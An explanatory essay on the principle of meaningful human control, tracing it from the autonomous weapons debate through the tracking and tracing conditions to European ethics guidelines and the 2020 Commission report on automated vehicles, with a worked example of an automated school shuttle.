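# Meaningful human control in European policy on automated vehicles and AI oversight

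## The two conditions and how to test a legal text against them

Meaningful human control is the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of important decisions and morally responsible for them. It began as a demand about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) then gave the principle a philosophical account with two conditions, tracking and tracing, and suggested that the account could also guide the design of civilian machines such as self-driving cars. European policy on automated vehicles and AI oversight has since used the phrase in some places and similar ideas in others. Judging whether a law keeps the substance of the account requires understanding the two conditions, which require less direct human involvement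 than the phrase suggests and much more human understanding.

### Origins in the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on weapons control. A defence minister had promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and said this could be entirely legal. Article 36 replied that a promise of human control alone means little, since even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human setting some of its mission parameters. It asked for control over each individual attack. The people responsible should have adequate information about the target and the weapon's effects, a human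 should take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the outcome.

Three years later, in a paper for a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Article 36 (2016) based the demand on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The organisation left the word "meaningful" open to signal that states still had to work out what kind of control they wanted.

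*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), records two different readings of control. Some people took it to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision. Others thought that sound design and reliable functioning could provide enough control without a human "in the loop", meaning someone who must approve each attack before it happens.

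The demand for meaningful human control grew out of a worry about blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had argued that the people behind a learning machine can lose the ability to predict its behaviour, and that it is then wrong to hold them responsible for what it does. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, where a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised the same problem for weapons. He asked whom a court should try if an autonomous weapon commits what would ordinarily be a war crime. He considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, found none of them suitable, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

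The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily produce a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an intermediate position. They consider a gap a real danger, but think it arises under specifiable conditions, so designers and institutions can address it.

### Guidance control

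They complained that policymakers and engineers in the weapons debate had a principle but no theory of it, and so could not tell which rules or designs followed from it. They took their theory from the compatibilists, philosophers of free will who think people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have ordinary causes. This choice matters for machines because compatibilists do not think responsibility depends on a special human power to escape causation. If it did, handing any decision to a machine might destroy responsibility.

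The theory is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of "guidance control". As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present it, a person has guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it meets two requirements. First, the process must be moderately responsive to reasons: given strong reasons to act or to hold back, it would lead the person to recognise them and behave rightly across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic fails this requirement if he sees someone in the street who needs help and knows he ought to go out, but cannot. Second, the process must be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of those effects, and both beliefs must rest appropriately on her evidence. A brainwashed person does not meet this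 requirement, but someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin does, because she knows what she relied on and cannot blame the coin.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about processes inside one person's head. The Delft account treats an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, so the two requirements apply to the whole arrangement of operators, interfaces and software. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

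### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system under meaningful human control should "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This requirement applies however many layers of software or hardware separate the human from the final effect.

For the idea of responsiveness they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true and justified belief is not yet knowledge, because it may be true by luck; the belief must also track the fact. Suppose a military officer uses some method to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks their presence if two conditional statements hold:

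- if children were not present, the method would not report that they were;
- if children were present, the method would report that they were.

Both statements concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a run of correct answers cannot show that they are true. The paper's example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error on the photographs it was given. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

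The tracking condition requires a system to track the morally relevant facts, and to track the relevant people's reasons and put them into effect, so that a change in either would change its behaviour. Probabilistic systems can qualify if they meet a reasonable threshold of reliability for their purpose. The system does not need a general capacity for moral understanding. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracking can depend on what the users know. For example, a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent too much fuel tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told.

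The reasons a system tracks must be human, but the definition does not specify whose they must be. They may belong to an operator, a designer, a legislator or a policymaker, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this must be settled case by case. They also concede that meaningful human control does not protect against wicked controllers. In their example, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count both conditions as satisfied, since the weapon does what she wants for the reasons she has, and she is plainly culpable.

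That verdict is hard to reconcile with a condition about *moral* reasons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) traced the problem to the word "reasons", which can mean motivating reasons, the considerations that move a person, or normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an act. Most participants in the debate had assumed something close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argued that the account needs normative reasons and that a design which tracks the wrong kind is morally problematic. The commander's weapon would presumably fail the condition on his reading. The ambiguity also matters for law, because a rule that makes a vehicle obey its user serves motivating reasons, while a rule that makes it protect pedestrians whatever its user wants comes closer to serving normative ones.

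### The tracing condition

Philosophers of responsibility already used the idea of tracing for cases like the drunk driver. He may be too incapacitated to count as responsible at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to extend the idea from one person at two different times to cases involving many people and a machine.

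They use aviation to show what that involves. A pilot normally defers to an automatic collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. He has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and the system later traps him, his responsibility traces back to the omission. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if he did his part and they failed to do theirs, responsibility traces to them. Designers owe users a system that does not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

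The condition itself requires at least one human, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who meets two demands:

- the person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- the person understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may justly praise, blame or otherwise judge them morally, given their role and what the system does to the world.

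Somebody must understand the machine and know that they will answer for it. The restated condition adds that one person must meet both demands "at the same time". In the paper's example of a failure, the programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders know that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. There is still a responsibility gap, even though someone in the chain meets each demand.

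The paper is less clear about how much awareness the second demand requires. By the letter of the definition, people need only be *in a position* to understand that they are answerable. In discussing commanders, however, the paper says that control may be missing if they do not actually perceive the system's actions as their own, however strict their legal obligation. This standard is harder to meet, and a law that merely tells people they are answerable might satisfy the definition without meeting it.

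A rule on liability does not close the gap by itself either. Some forms of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that if legislators assign that sort of responsibility to someone who lacks the matching control, the result may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Tracing is meant to ensure that there are people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as to find someone to blame after one.

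### Why a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient

The presence of a human is therefore weak evidence of meaningful human control. A person in the loop may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter most morally. Or she may lack the information or options to influence it at all, as when her only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even someone who contributes substantially and intentionally may misjudge what the system can do.

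More surprisingly, the claim is also that control does not require such a person. Several writers on weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda, writing about NATO in 2016, replied that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before deploying the weapon, even if no human is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree in principle that a controller may be far away in space and time from the effects of her decision. They disagree with Roorda about the facts, because an official procedure can require a general to assess an autonomous weapon before deploying it without making him capable of doing so. He would have to weigh, among other things, the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with humanitarian law in that particular place, the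 enemy's chances of tampering with its software, and the training of those who monitor it.

The same applies to a stop button, because someone who does not know when the machine is likely to fail has no good basis for pressing it. But a system that nobody can halt while it is operating could in principle meet both conditions, if it responds to the right reasons and someone upstream understands it and knows they will answer for it. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) accordingly describes meaningful human control as a matter of how humans can exert control even when they are not in operational control.

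The power to intervene is therefore separate from the two conditions, though legal texts often add it. Article 36 included the potential for timely intervention among its elements of control because information about the context becomes more outdated the longer a weapon operates. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), co-written by van den Hoven, proposed as a separate property that a person's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. The 2018 account also gives this power some weight, since its aims include having people who can prevent bad outcomes. But people can also prevent bad outcomes by changing the design or refusing to deploy the system, and a law can grant broad power to intervene without addressing either condition.

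### What the account implies for civilian machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that human control deserves protection wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy are at stake. They reasoned that traffic accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people as much as military operations do. They used automated driving as their example and offered it as a first sketch.

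Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed that, under the tracking condition, an automated vehicle should always comply with all the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, and sometimes with unwritten conventions that reflect real interests of road users. It should perhaps not follow an individual driver's idiosyncratic reading of those norms. They acknowledged in a footnote that people will probably disagree about which norms a vehicle should follow. They also observed that engineers can improve tracking by changing the road. A vehicle that cannot safely deal with cyclists and pedestrians may still be under meaningful human control if it runs in a separate lane where it never meets them.

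Tracing, in their view, makes social and institutional practice part of the design task. With assisted cruise control, somebody must decide which operations go to the computer and which stay with the driver, and must also find out through psychological research whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do their part when the car requires it. The findings may call for new training and new kinds of driving licence, and liability rules alone would not be enough.

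### The five questions

Five questions turn the two conditions into a checklist for a legal or policy text.

1. Whose reasons count? The tracking condition leaves this blank, so any text that regulates a system's behaviour fills it in, openly or by default.
2. Must responsiveness be shown? This comes from the words "demonstrably and verifiably". To pass, a text has to make somebody produce evidence of how the system would behave if the relevant facts or reasons were different.
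3. Must someone understand the system? This is the first demand of tracing, and it covers effects in the world as well as technical capabilities.
4. Must someone know they are answerable? This is the second demand. A clause that makes a company liable does not yet ensure that any person is aware of their own responsibility.
5. Must that be the same person? Without this, the programmers and commanders described above would pass.

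The answers are a matter of degree. For example, a duty to supply instructions partly satisfies the third question, and a duty to check that somebody has understood them satisfies it more fully. The questions apply to what a text *requires*, because a manufacturer may voluntarily do everything on the list even if the law requires none of it.

The second and fourth call for caution because the Delft researchers' later wording leaves out parts of the original. When Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate the tracking condition, they omit "demonstrably and verifiably", and they reduce tracing to a "proper moral and technical understanding" on the part of at least one person. Awareness of responsibility appears only in one of their four design properties. If a policy text lacks these elements, its drafters may have followed a summary of the account rather than deliberately weakened it.

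### An automated shuttle passing a school

Suppose a town runs a small automated shuttle along a street with a primary school and a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour. Nobody on board can drive, but a supervisor in a control room watches several shuttles on screens and can stop any of them. One morning the shuttle approaches as children gather at the kerb between parked cars.

How fast the shuttle should go depends on whose reasons count. The town's traffic rules permit 30, but a considerate driver would go much slower for the sake of the children and their parents. The passengers and the company would like it to arrive on time. Calvert describes a scale that helps to sort these reasons, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio devised for automated driving. Society's values and norms are "distal" reasons, which bear on why a system adopts a strategy. A driver's reasons are "proximal", which means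 they bear on how the system carries the strategy out. Because the shuttle has no driver, somebody has to build in the consideration that a driver would have shown on the spot. If the law requires only compliance with traffic rules, the shuttle has to follow only the reasons that the public authority has written down, and it may lawfully pass at 30.

One test of a legal text is whether it requires evidence of responsiveness. Suppose the shuttle slowed to 15 outside the school every morning of a three-month trial, but only because its software reduces speed on that stretch on weekdays between eight and nine. The shuttle was tracking the time of day rather than the children. It would pass the same children at full speed at a Saturday school fair, for the same reason that the classifier would have mistaken a husky for a wolf. Adequate evidence would have to include tests with children present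 outside school hours and tests during school hours without them. The town could also put up a fence along the kerb, which would remove most of the occasions on which the difference matters.

The condition requires at least one person to understand the system. The engineer knows that low winter sun makes the cameras miss small figures. The supervisor had half a day of training and believes that the shuttle detects every pedestrian. The engineer's understanding is enough to meet the condition, even though the supervisor lacks it.

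The supervisor meets the requirement that someone know they are answerable. His name is in the shift log, and he knows that parents and police would come to him after an accident. The engineer, however, assumes that the control room is responsible for safety in daily operation.

If the law does not require the same person to have both the knowledge and the responsibility, this arrangement complies and the gap remains. The engineer knows about the low sun but does not think it is her job to act on it, and the supervisor would act but does not know about it. The town could close the gap by teaching the supervisor about the cameras, or by having the engineer approve the route in her own name with a clear understanding of what her approval means.

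The supervisor had a stop button throughout, and it changed none of the five answers, but it would matter once he knows about the cameras. It is then fair to hold him responsible for the shuttle only if he can act on that knowledge, and a video delay of several seconds might leave him responsible but unable to intervene in time.

### Three kinds of uptake

A text can resemble the account for different reasons. To identify the reason, a reader needs some evidence about where the text came from as well as answers to the five questions.

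A legal text may use the term "meaningful human control" without adopting its content. A policy document would do this if it endorsed meaningful human control but asked only for a human who can press stop. The term had lost part of its meaning by 2014, when UNIDIR noticed that people were dropping Article 36's qualification "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control.

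A legal text may also adopt the idea of meaningful human control without using the phrase. For example, a regulation might use only the word "supervision", while its drafters cite the 2018 paper and require both proof of responsiveness and a trained person who knows they will answer for the system. A search for the phrase would miss this influence. Establishing it requires citations, drafting records or shared authors.

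Finally, a text may resemble the theory without any evidence that it derives from it. In November 2012, some months before Article 36 published its critique, the United States Department of Defense issued a directive requiring that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. UNIDIR points out that this overlaps with meaningful human control, but the directive cannot have borrowed from a theory that appeared in 2018. Lawmakers who regulate a dangerous machine have many reasons of their own to want a competent human near it. Similarity to the two conditions is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a text borrowed from them. This caution is particularly important for Article 14 of the AI Act, which uses the term "human oversight".

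## Ethics statements that carried the principle beyond weapons, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, three public bodies issued statements on the ethics of artificial intelligence that bear on human control of civilian machines. A group of ethicists who advise the European Commission published theirs in March 2018. A larger expert group convened by the Commission followed with guidelines in April 2019, and UNESCO adopted a worldwide recommendation in November 2021. None of these texts is binding, but they were available to the experts who later advised the Commission on automated vehicles and to the drafters of the AI Act. Over those three years, the preferred word changed from "control" to "oversight".

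### The ethics group's statement of March 2018

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, observed that there seemed to be a broad consensus in debates about lethal autonomous weapons and autonomous vehicles that "Meaningful Human Control is essential for moral responsibility". It took the principle to mean that "humans - and not computers and their algorithms - should ultimately remain in control", and that humans are therefore morally responsible.

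The statement barely extends the principle beyond weapons. It mentions vehicles in one sentence, and the two later passages that use the phrase both concern weapons. The group's only reference for the principle is to the weapons campaigners at Article 36, and it cites nobody for the consensus about vehicles. It did give a reason to think the principle would carry over, namely that the software in an autonomous weapon differs little from that in many civilian systems. But the statement ends with nine ethical principles meant to guide future law, and none of them contains the phrase.

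The membership list shows that van den Hoven helped write the statement. He was one of fifteen members and the rapporteur, who prepares the text for the others. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from his university, TU Delft, called him the "sole rapporteur". This is the firmest link between the philosophical account and European policy, since he worked on both in the same year.

Given that link, the statement contains surprisingly little of the theory. It does not cite the 2018 paper or mention tracking and tracing. It even says that attention must now turn to what meaningful human control over weapons is, though its rapporteur had his own detailed answer. Perhaps fifteen people could not agree on one member's theory, or nobody thought a short statement needed one. A policymaker who read only the statement would have learned the term and a one-sentence explanation of it.

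That explanation also differs from the Delft account in how it relates responsibility to control. The group treats responsibility as following from human control. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, awareness of responsibility is part of control, which is incomplete until somebody understands that they will have to answer for the system. The group comes closer to this view in a passage that does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Under the principle of autonomy, it derives from human freedom a "human responsibility and thus control over and knowledge about ‘autonomous’ systems". Here the group starts from responsibility and treats control and knowledge as what a responsible person needs.

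The group was fairly definite about whose reasons count. It said autonomous systems should serve the social and environmental good, as defined through democratic deliberation, and their effects should align with a plurality of human values and rights. It criticised the attention given to "trolley problems", thought experiments in which a car must choose whom to kill in an unavoidable crash, because they neglect the earlier decisions that led to the dilemma and the question of who weighs conflicting values during design. The group also wanted users to be able to intervene or switch a system off when they consider this morally required. It did not say what should happen if a user's moral judgement conflicts with the public's.

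The statement is weaker on evidence. Under it, developers must test systems strictly before release for harm to users and surroundings, resistance to hacking and emotional safety. A system could pass these tests without anyone learning how it would behave if the morally relevant facts were different. The group asks which values these systems "effectively and demonstrably serve", but lists this among the open questions and makes nobody responsible for answering it.

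The group gives more attention to understanding, because it thinks users cannot intervene in systems that are not transparent and predictable. The tracing condition, though, does not require anyone to understand a system's inner workings. A person can know that a camera fails in low sun without following the computation behind the failure. The group's emphasis on understanding therefore conflicts less than it may seem to with its claim that nobody can understand exactly how the program AlphaGo beat the human world champion at Go.

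The group also recognised that the wrong person might be blamed. It asked whether humans would become "moral ‘crumple zones’", placed in a system merely to absorb liability as the front of a car absorbs a collision, or would be well placed to take responsibility for what they do. It distinguished several senses of responsibility, including causing an outcome, having to explain it, having to pay for it and deserving blame, and held that none of them can pass to a machine. It called on governments to clarify who is liable for damage. But it did not propose a rule to prevent misplaced blame, such as requiring that a particular person be aware of their responsibility or that the person who answers for the system understand it.

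### The 2019 guidelines and their three modes of oversight

The Commission asked 52 experts to write fuller guidelines. In December 2018 these experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (2018), published their *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for consultation. The draft used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a sentence warning that lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack individual targets without it. The next sentence said that human beings must remain responsible and accountable for all casualties. Both were in a section on "critical concerns", where the members said they had not agreed on how far the areas it covered raised concerns. The final guidelines of April 2019 contain neither sentence.

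For AI in general, the draft had a separate requirement headed "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". Under this requirement, the more autonomy a system has, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, and humans should intervene more, or earlier, where the system's impact on society is greater. People who use AI at work should be free to depart from its recommendations.

In a footnote to this requirement, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence sorts systems into five levels of autonomy. It assigns responsibility at the two lowest levels to the developer, who has hard-coded the system's basic assumptions. It names nobody as responsible at the three higher levels, where behaviour depends on data or on the system's own model of the world. Systems at these higher levels are the unpredictable machines that worried Matthias. For the most autonomous systems, the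 group says only that some legal framework and international conventions seem necessary.

The final version reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven and began with "human agency and oversight". According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, this requirement means that AI should empower people to make informed decisions, and that there should be proper oversight mechanisms. The guidelines name three ways of providing them:

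- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The expert group conceded that this is often impossible or undesirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while designing the system, and they monitor it in operation.
- **Human-in-command:** people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. This includes deciding not to use it at all, or keeping the ability to override its decisions.

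The town in the previous section could claim two of these three modes of oversight for its automated shuttle, even if the software did not respond to the children and the supervisor did not know about the cameras. Human-in-the-loop oversight is hardly practical, because somebody in the control room would have to be ready to intervene in each steering and braking decision. The engineer who can change the software and the supervisor who watches the screens together provide human-on-the-loop oversight. The town provides human-in-command oversight, because it can decide whether the shuttle should use the school street at all.

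The reason is that each mode describes what a person can do, and being able to intervene guarantees neither tracking nor tracing. Human-in-command comes closest to the account because it puts the important decision before the system operates. But a town council that approves a shuttle may be no more able to assess it than the general was to assess his weapon.

The expert group decided whose reasons count by appealing to fundamental rights and, in the draft, also to the user. The draft said that systems that assist a user should centre on that user's wellbeing, as the user defines it. This suits a personal assistant better than a vehicle, whose passengers may want to go faster than is good for the people outside. The draft acknowledged that the interests of individuals and society may conflict, said there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs", and referred readers to the rights in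 the EU treaties.

One sentence in the draft comes close to requiring evidence of responsiveness. It requires AI systems to continue to behave as intended "when feedback signals become sparser", which at least concerns behaviour in changed conditions. However, a system can behave as its developer intended and still ignore a morally relevant fact that the developer never considered. The shuttle's schedule-based slowdown would meet this requirement if the developer intended the shuttle to follow the schedule.

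The draft did more to promote understanding, recommending telling customers and employees what a system can and cannot do, and training managers, developers, users and employers. It was less strict about answerability. Accountability could take the form of no-fault insurance, which compensates victims without establishing who was to blame. The draft also recommended designing systems so that auditors can trace individual decisions to inputs such as data and pre-trained models. The tracing condition, however, requires tracing decisions to a person, and an organisation could have a complete record of data even if nobody there feels responsible for the result.

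The assessment list attached to the final guidelines partly makes up for this. It includes questions about who the human in control is, and when and how that person can intervene. An organisation that answers honestly has to name somebody, and that person is then more likely to realise that others will hold them to account. But the guidelines do not require that person to understand the system's limits, so the engineer could still have the knowledge while the supervisor has the responsibility.

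### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

UNESCO's text, unlike the two European documents, was negotiated between governments. Outside experts wrote the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that 48 member states and two observers then sent comments. According to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, all 193 member states adopted the result. Consensus was easier to reach because the text is not binding. *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*, by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, notes that many states had stressed that the instrument was entirely voluntary. The organisation still expected the text to carry weight because it was the first authoritative instrument on AI that states had negotiated globally.

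Under the heading "Human oversight and determination", UNESCO (2021) asks states to ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system can be attributed to physical persons or existing legal entities at every stage of the system's life. Human oversight here includes public oversight as well as oversight by individuals. People may hand over control in limited contexts because a machine does the job better, but that decision must remain theirs. As a rule, they should not leave decisions about life and death to AI.

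The word "existing" in the attribution rule prevents a manufacturer from shifting blame to a new kind of legal person created for the machine. A victim would always have somebody to pursue, which addresses one part of the responsibility gap. But Matthias worried that nobody could *fairly* be held responsible, and attribution alone cannot settle whether the person or company had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame.

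The phrase "or existing legal entities" also weakens the link with tracing, since a company can be liable without any employee feeling answerable. In the example of the overconfident commanders and the programmers who felt no responsibility, holding the state that employs them all responsible would satisfy UNESCO's rule. So would holding the company that runs the shuttle responsible. Its liability may well give the company a reason to train the supervisor, but the text does not require it to.

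The UNESCO Recommendation refers to human rights, and its provision for public oversight allows society's reasons to count alongside the operator's. It calls for audits and impact assessments, which could produce evidence of responsiveness if designed to do so, but it does not require them to compare a system's behaviour under different morally relevant circumstances. Its principle of "awareness and literacy" promotes public understanding of AI, which is worthwhile but does not replace the need for an informed supervisor. The Recommendation does not require that the same person be both knowledgeable and answerable.

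Taken literally, the restriction on life-and-death decisions would seem to rule out an automated vehicle that must choose within a fraction of a second how to avoid a child. It was presumably meant for more deliberate decisions, such as whether to attack a target or withdraw medical treatment. The Delft account doesn't need an exception for split-second decisions, because it can accept a machine making them if the system meets both conditions.

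### Documented influence and mere resemblance

Delft's link to the ethics group is well documented, since van den Hoven belonged to both. The ethics group's link to the 2019 guidelines is also documented. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence credited the ethics group's nine principles in its draft. It took its own five from AI4People, a project that had condensed six sets of principles, including those nine. But the ethics group discussed meaningful human control before its list of principles and left it out of the list itself, so anyone who used only the list would not have seen the phrase.

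In March 2018, TU Delft described the statement as the "cornerstone" of the ethics guidelines still to come, but this was a university's announcement about its own professor. The draft's account of its sources makes the statement look like one contribution among several. The draft also cites a second Delft philosopher, Ibo van de Poel, for a method of translating values into design requirements, but that method concerns designing for values in general and does not bring in the two conditions.

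Some similarities have no such record. The ethics group wanted people to be able to choose "whether, when and how to delegate" decisions to machines. Human-in-command gives them much the same choice, and so does UNESCO's rule that the decision to hand over control must remain with humans. The wording is close enough to make borrowing plausible, especially in the guidelines, but the idea that people should decide when to use a machine is obvious, and several groups could have reached it separately.

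The evidence of a link to Delft is even weaker for UNESCO. UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* identifies a preliminary study by the organisation's own World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology as the origin of the Recommendation. The Recommendation's concern with attributing responsibility resembles tracing, but this is weak evidence of a link because lawyers have always needed somebody to hold liable.

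### From control to oversight

The change from "control" to "oversight" also changed what a text has to regulate. Control, in the Delft sense, is a relation between people's reasons and what a system does, so it depends partly on how the system behaves. Oversight is something people do, and a supervisor can watch a shuttle attentively all day even if the shuttle would fail to respond to a child on a Saturday. Appointing a person and giving them a screen can therefore satisfy a rule about oversight, even if no one examines what the machine responds to. This weakens tracking most. Part of tracing survives, because overseers need some understanding to do their work and lawmakers can require it.

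The new vocabulary also had advantages. The ethics group never said what would count as "meaningful" human control, and an engineer could not have built anything from its one-sentence explanation. The three modes at least describe arrangements that an organisation can set up and an inspector can check. Oversight can also include regulators and the public, who do not operate the machines but whose reasons, on the Delft account, may be the ones a vehicle should follow.

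The ethics group's statement had already used the phrase without the two conditions, so the expert group was not responsible for removing them when it dropped the phrase. By 2019 the phrase carried little of the theory. In the draft, the expert group's members recorded a disagreement about a list of critical concerns, one of which included the phrase, but no objection to the Delft account.

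## The Commission expert report on connected and automated vehicles

In September 2020 the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert report by Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) with twenty recommendations for manufacturers and operators, policymakers and researchers. These vehicles take over some or all of the driving and exchange data wirelessly with their surroundings. The ethics group of 2018 had used the phrase "meaningful human control" without the theory behind it. The 2020 report does not use the phrase, but one of its recommendations contains nearly the whole tracing condition. The report includes much less of the tracking condition.

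### Authors, process and standing

The group had fourteen members. Its chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, is a social psychologist known for the "moral machine" experiment, in which people online chose whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash. Its rapporteur was Filippo Santoni de Sio, who co-wrote the 2018 account of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio's *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021) lists the others as three moral philosophers, two lawyers, four transport engineers, a data scientist, a traffic psychologist and a social scientist.

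After ministers, the Commission and industry met in Frankfurt in September 2017, member states formed a task force on the subject, and the task force recommended a discussion at European level. The Commission announced the expert group in its 2018 mobility strategy. The group held six formal meetings between June 2019 and June 2020, including a workshop where researchers, policymakers, associations and companies could propose changes to a draft.

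The report is not binding. The Commission printed a notice that the views were the authors' own, and the expert group's members spoke for themselves rather than for the Commission or their employers. But they hoped to influence the law, since they wrote that some of the recommendations might help develop new regulations.

### Dutch and German precursors

Santoni de Sio had already proposed meaningful human control as a basis for policy in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (2016), a white paper commissioned from TU Delft by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government agency that manages the country's main roads. According to Connekt (2016), a Dutch mobility network, the paper reports on symposia where people from the car industry, road management, law and insurance discussed what to expect from a machine that has to make such choices.

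He openly took the idea from the weapons debate. Cars are not designed to injure or kill but may do so by accident, so he thought some of the same concerns applied. He expected that over the following 10 to 15 years ordinary cars would gain an automated mode, and slow "pods" would spread from separate tracks into mixed traffic while a supervisor, possibly remote, monitored them continuously. The school shuttle is a vehicle of the second kind. He argued that with the right design, people could keep meaningful human control over both kinds of vehicle. He thought full automation might also be compatible with such control in principle, but problematic given the technology and law of the time.

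The German Ethics Commission published its guidelines through the federal transport ministry in 2017. Bonnefon and colleagues credit it and the later task force with calling for public participation and reinforcing the ban on using factors such as age and gender to program crash avoidance. Both had also warned that deciding who is liable for a crash might become harder. The 2020 experts went further than the German guidelines by wanting vehicles to correct existing inequalities between road users. They also added advice on what a vehicle should do in an unavoidable crash to the German list of what it must not do.

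### A phrase found only in the endnotes

"Meaningful human control" occurs three times in the 2020 report, each time in the title of an academic paper cited in the endnotes (59, 60 and 64). Endnote 59 supports a remark that users may lack the abilities, skills or motivation for their new role. Endnotes 60 and 64 are attached to the sentences in Recommendations 18 and 19 that require "at least one human person" behind a vehicle's behaviour. Endnote 64 cites the 2018 paper.

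There is good evidence that the experts borrowed the idea of meaningful human control without using the phrase. They cite the source at the sentence that resembles it, and one of the source's authors was their rapporteur. None of the ethics statements from 2018 to 2021 has a link this direct.

The experts gave no reason for leaving the phrase out. Santoni de Sio had not abandoned it, since he made it central to the white paper and used it as a section heading in his 2021 article. In a footnote to that article, he warned that his presentation reflected his own view and not necessarily the whole group's. Some of the others may not have shared his vocabulary, but this is a guess.

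### Five kinds of responsibility

The experts think automation redistributes responsibility and does not, as is commonly assumed, reduce it. Manufacturers and policymakers face heavier demands, and users face different ones. Drawing on work by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand, the experts distinguish five kinds of responsibility, each with its own "responsibility gap". Obligation and virtue concern what people should do in future, and the other three concern what has already happened.

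| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap arises |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Having duties to avoid future harm | The technology is new and nobody has specified who must do what |
| Virtue | Being able and motivated to carry out those duties | Organisations fail to build and reward a culture of responsibility |
| Accountability | Explaining what happened and one's own part in it | No forum exists where people have to explain their actions |
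| Culpability | Being open to blame or punishment | It is unclear who was responsible for an error |
| Liability | Compensating victims | The law is incomplete, has loopholes or is badly applied |

The distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. The High-Level Expert Group's draft guidelines of December 2018 presented no-fault insurance as a form of accountability. In the 2020 scheme, it addresses only liability. Bonnefon and colleagues accept such insurance, but add that neither it nor a manufacturer's willingness to pay should excuse anyone from preventing harm, explaining it or accepting blame for it.

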